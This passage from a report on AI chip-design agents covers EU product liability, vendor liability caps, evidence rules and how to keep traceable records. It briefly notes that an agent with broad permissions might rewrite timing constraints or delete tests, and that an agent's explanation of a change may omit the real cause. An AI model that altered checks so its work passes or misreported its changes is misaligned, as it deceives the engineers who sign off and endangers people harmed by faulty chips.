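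Independent checking works much better when an agent's output varies or its model changes. The agent doesn't have to produce the same layout twice, because the checks apply to the one layout that the team releases. If the team switches to a better model, it can run the same checks on the new output, though it should repeat its planted-fault trials.

Possible errors are harder to list for an agent than for a conventional design tool. A synthesis tool can fail in many ways, but it doesn't normally rewrite the timing constraints or delete a test. An agent can do anything its permissions allow, so a team that gives it full access can hardly argue that the checks cover all potential errors. Locking the constraints, tests and rule files shortens the list of possible errors, and assessors can verify permissions more easily than they can predict a model's behaviour.

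### Who pays when nobody is hurt

Most faulty chips cause financial loss rather than injury, and contracts determine who pays for the masks, scrapped wafers and missed deliveries. In their licences, commercial software vendors commonly promise little about the correctness of results and cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. Model providers' terms usually make business customers responsible for checking the output. Some providers promise to defend customers against copyright claims over that output, but this wouldn't cover a design error such as a timer counter that is one bit too short.

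A liability cap can leave a chip company with little compensation even when its claim is strong. Suppose the company pays $600,000 a year for an agent, and the licence limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If the agent causes a fault that requires a new $15 million mask set, and the company proves that the vendor broke the contract, it recovers 4% of the cost of the masks and nothing for the delay.

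A buyer that relies on a claim such as "self-verifying" should therefore ask for a contract that defines the claim and provides a remedy if the tool doesn't meet it. Vendors will probably resist, because they don't control the customer's specification or constraints. Narrower promises might be easier to get, such as that the agent won't write to locked files, that the vendor will give notice before it changes the model, and that the customer can have the agent's logs.

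The factory's position is simpler, since it checks only the layout's geometry. The usual division looks something like this, though the actual agreement decides:

| What went wrong | Who usually pays | What the dispute is likely to be about |
|---|---|---|
| The layout passed DRC, but the logic is wrong | Chip company | Very little |
| The wafers miss the factory's agreed electrical limits | Factory, often by replacing them | Measurements of test structures on the wafer |
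| The layout passed DRC, but the rule file was wrong | Depends on the agreement | Whether the factory promised that its rules were sufficient |
| A shape covered by a waiver causes failures | Depends on the waiver | Who accepted the risk, and for which exact shapes |
| A purchased block contains a bug | Chip company first, then perhaps the supplier | Whether the company used the block as documented |

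An agent makes the case in the first row more likely, because it can misread the specification and still produce a layout that passes every rule. The factory has then done its job, so the chip company pays for the wafers and the next set of masks.

### When a faulty chip injures someone

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853), which replaces rules from 1985, makes manufacturers liable even if no one was careless. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A chip company can't avoid liability by showing that its reviewers worked hard or that an agent made the mistake.

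The directive defines products as movable things, including electricity and software, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. A chip is both a product and a component of whatever contains it. A company that has a product designed or manufactured counts as its manufacturer, so a chip company with no factory is covered. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Slowness alone doesn't make a chip defective, but a chip that delays a car's brakes may be.

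Suppose the brake timer was designed with the unjustified two-cycle exception. In cold weather the interrupt comes late, so a car hits a garage and a delivery van.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| The driver's injuries | Yes |
| The neighbour's garage | Yes, unless it is used only for business |
| Holiday photos lost from the driver's laptop | Yes, if the data can't be recovered free of charge |
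| The car itself | No |
| The delivery van | No, if it is used only for business |
| The recall, new masks and lost sales | No |

The driver can claim the full amount from the carmaker or the chip company, and whichever pays can try to recover money from others who are liable. If a liable manufacturer is outside the EU, the driver can also claim from the importer. No contract can limit what the injured person receives. The EU lets a large manufacturer agree not to recover money from a small company whose software it builds into a product, but this exception doesn't cover a design agent, because the chip company uses the agent without building it into the chip.

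It is less certain whether the other companies are liable. A component maker can escape liability if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from the instructions of that product's maker. The factory, which also manufactures the chip, might therefore argue that it only followed the chip company's layout. The chip company could use the same defence if the carmaker had specified the wrong timer interval.

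The layout file might count as a product. The directive covers "digital manufacturing files", which contain the information needed to make an object by automatically controlling machines such as drills, lathes, mills and 3D printers. A chip layout seems to fit this definition, since it determines the pattern on the masks, but courts haven't settled the question. If it fits, a company that sells finished layout blocks could be liable as their manufacturer. Source code alone doesn't count as a product, so a supplier of RTL might be treated differently.

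The tool vendor and the model provider are much harder targets for an injured driver than the carmaker and the chip company. The vendor's and provider's software is a product, and the directive treats AI providers as manufacturers, but the driver would still have to connect a defect in the agent to a line of constraints, that line to a slow path, and the path to the crash.

### Evidence and defences

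Once a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the chip company to disclose relevant evidence and can require it to present that evidence in an understandable form. The court can protect trade secrets during disclosure. If the company fails to disclose what it has, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the case is so technical that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving it, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut both presumptions.

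European Union law allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This matters for chip design because a design fault is in every chip made from the same masks, whereas a manufacturing flaw may affect only a few.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. What its own engineers knew doesn't matter. An assertion of a few lines would have exposed the two-cycle exception, so this defence would fail even if the reviewers had thousands of changes to check.

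A company that can still update a product's firmware may be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety. A firmware workaround for a silicon bug can reduce the danger, but the company may also be liable if the workaround is faulty.

### Which countries have the law in place

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December in the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). EU product law generally applies to each individual item according to when it was sold, so copies of a chip designed in 2023 are probably covered if they are sold after the cutoff.

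Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts and seven that had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

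Chip makers get little protection when a country is late in writing the directive into national law. Courts normally can't apply a directive directly against a private company, so an injured person there may have to rely on the old national rules for a while. But courts must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can, and the same chip will probably also be on sale in Germany.

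The national laws won't be identical. Finland plans to keep barring defendants from arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect, and the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions. A separate AI Liability Directive might have settled more questions about agents, but the EU withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October lawmakers were split over bringing them back.

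### The record that makes responsibility traceable

If a chip fails in a car three years after tape-out, the engineer who approved a constraint may have left the company and the model that wrote it may no longer exist, so the company needs a record that someone else can follow.

| Question after a failure | What the team should have kept |
|---|---|
| Which chips have the fault? | The checksum of the released layout, linked to the mask set and production lots |
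| Which run introduced it? | Every file change, with the command, the time and the account that made it |
| Which agent was it? | Model name and version, settings, skill files and wrapper versions |
| What did people ask it to do? | The full prompt and all later messages |
| What did the checks show? | Raw reports, with the scripts, constraints and tool versions behind them |
| Who accepted the risk? | Each approval and waiver, with a name, a date, the reason and the evidence that person saw |
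| What did nobody read? | The list of changes that passed automatically, and the results of any sampling |

The last row is easy to leave out. Without it, a signature on the release suggests that someone reviewed everything.

The company can't recreate a run from the prompt and model version alone, since the model may give a different answer or no longer be available. The team has to save the files and commands that the agent produced. The agent's explanation of a change is worth keeping too, but it is weaker evidence than the command log because it may leave out the real cause.

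Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to emerge. If a carmaker first sells a car containing the timer chip in 2035, a claim could begin as late as 2045, or 2060 for a slow-emerging injury. Prompts and tool logs may contain confidential process data that the PDK agreement requires the company to delete, so before the project starts, the company should negotiate an exception that lets it keep these records.

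A company without records of its design runs can't easily rebut a presumption that its chip was defective, show that the carmaker specified the wrong interval, or recover money from a supplier. It also can't tell which of its other chips went through the same faulty run. Some managers may still think it safer to keep less, because a detailed log can also show that a reviewer ignored a warning, and the disclosure rule covers only evidence that the company has.

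### Is it fair to hold the signer answerable?

The directive makes companies pay, so an injured driver doesn't need to prove that an engineer was careless. The engineer who signed off on the design may still lose their job or reputation, which may be unfair if an agent produced more work than anyone could read.

There is a good case for holding the engineer who signs off the chip answerable for it. Someone needs a strong reason to stop a bad release, and a bad release has little consequence for the agent or, under a typical liability cap, for its vendor. Long before agents arrived, engineers were also signing for things they hadn't read, because nobody reads a million-gate netlist or every line of a purchased processor. The signature means that the engineer judged the evidence good enough, and a competent engineer can judge an agent's work the same way, by looking at the checks, the exceptions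 and the gaps.

But the older practice depended on tools that behaved consistently and colleagues who could explain their decisions. An agent may make a plausible change for no good reason, and nobody may be able to explain it. The signer often does not control the schedule, the choice of model or the number of reviewers. If a company runs an agent that makes 600 changes a week, pays for 20 hours of review and then blames the signer for a missed exception, it makes one engineer answer for its own decision. The next signer also learns to approve quickly and write little down.

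Answerability should probably follow what each person could decide and check:

- An engineer who approved the two-cycle exception without asking for a proof is answerable for it.
- If a bug in the equivalence checker let a logic change through, and the team had tested the checker properly, the company should bear the loss without blaming the signer.
- If a manager cut the review from 22 hours to ten, the manager is answerable for what the missing hours would probably have caught.

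Sign-off works only if the signer can refuse without being punished, and if the signed statement specifies what they did and did not review. For the timer, it could read: "I approved the check scripts and all ten changes to constraints and tests. I read 15 of the 150 optimisations and found no errors. I did not read the other 135." The project lead can then release the chip on that basis or pay for more review, and either decision goes into the record under the lead's name.
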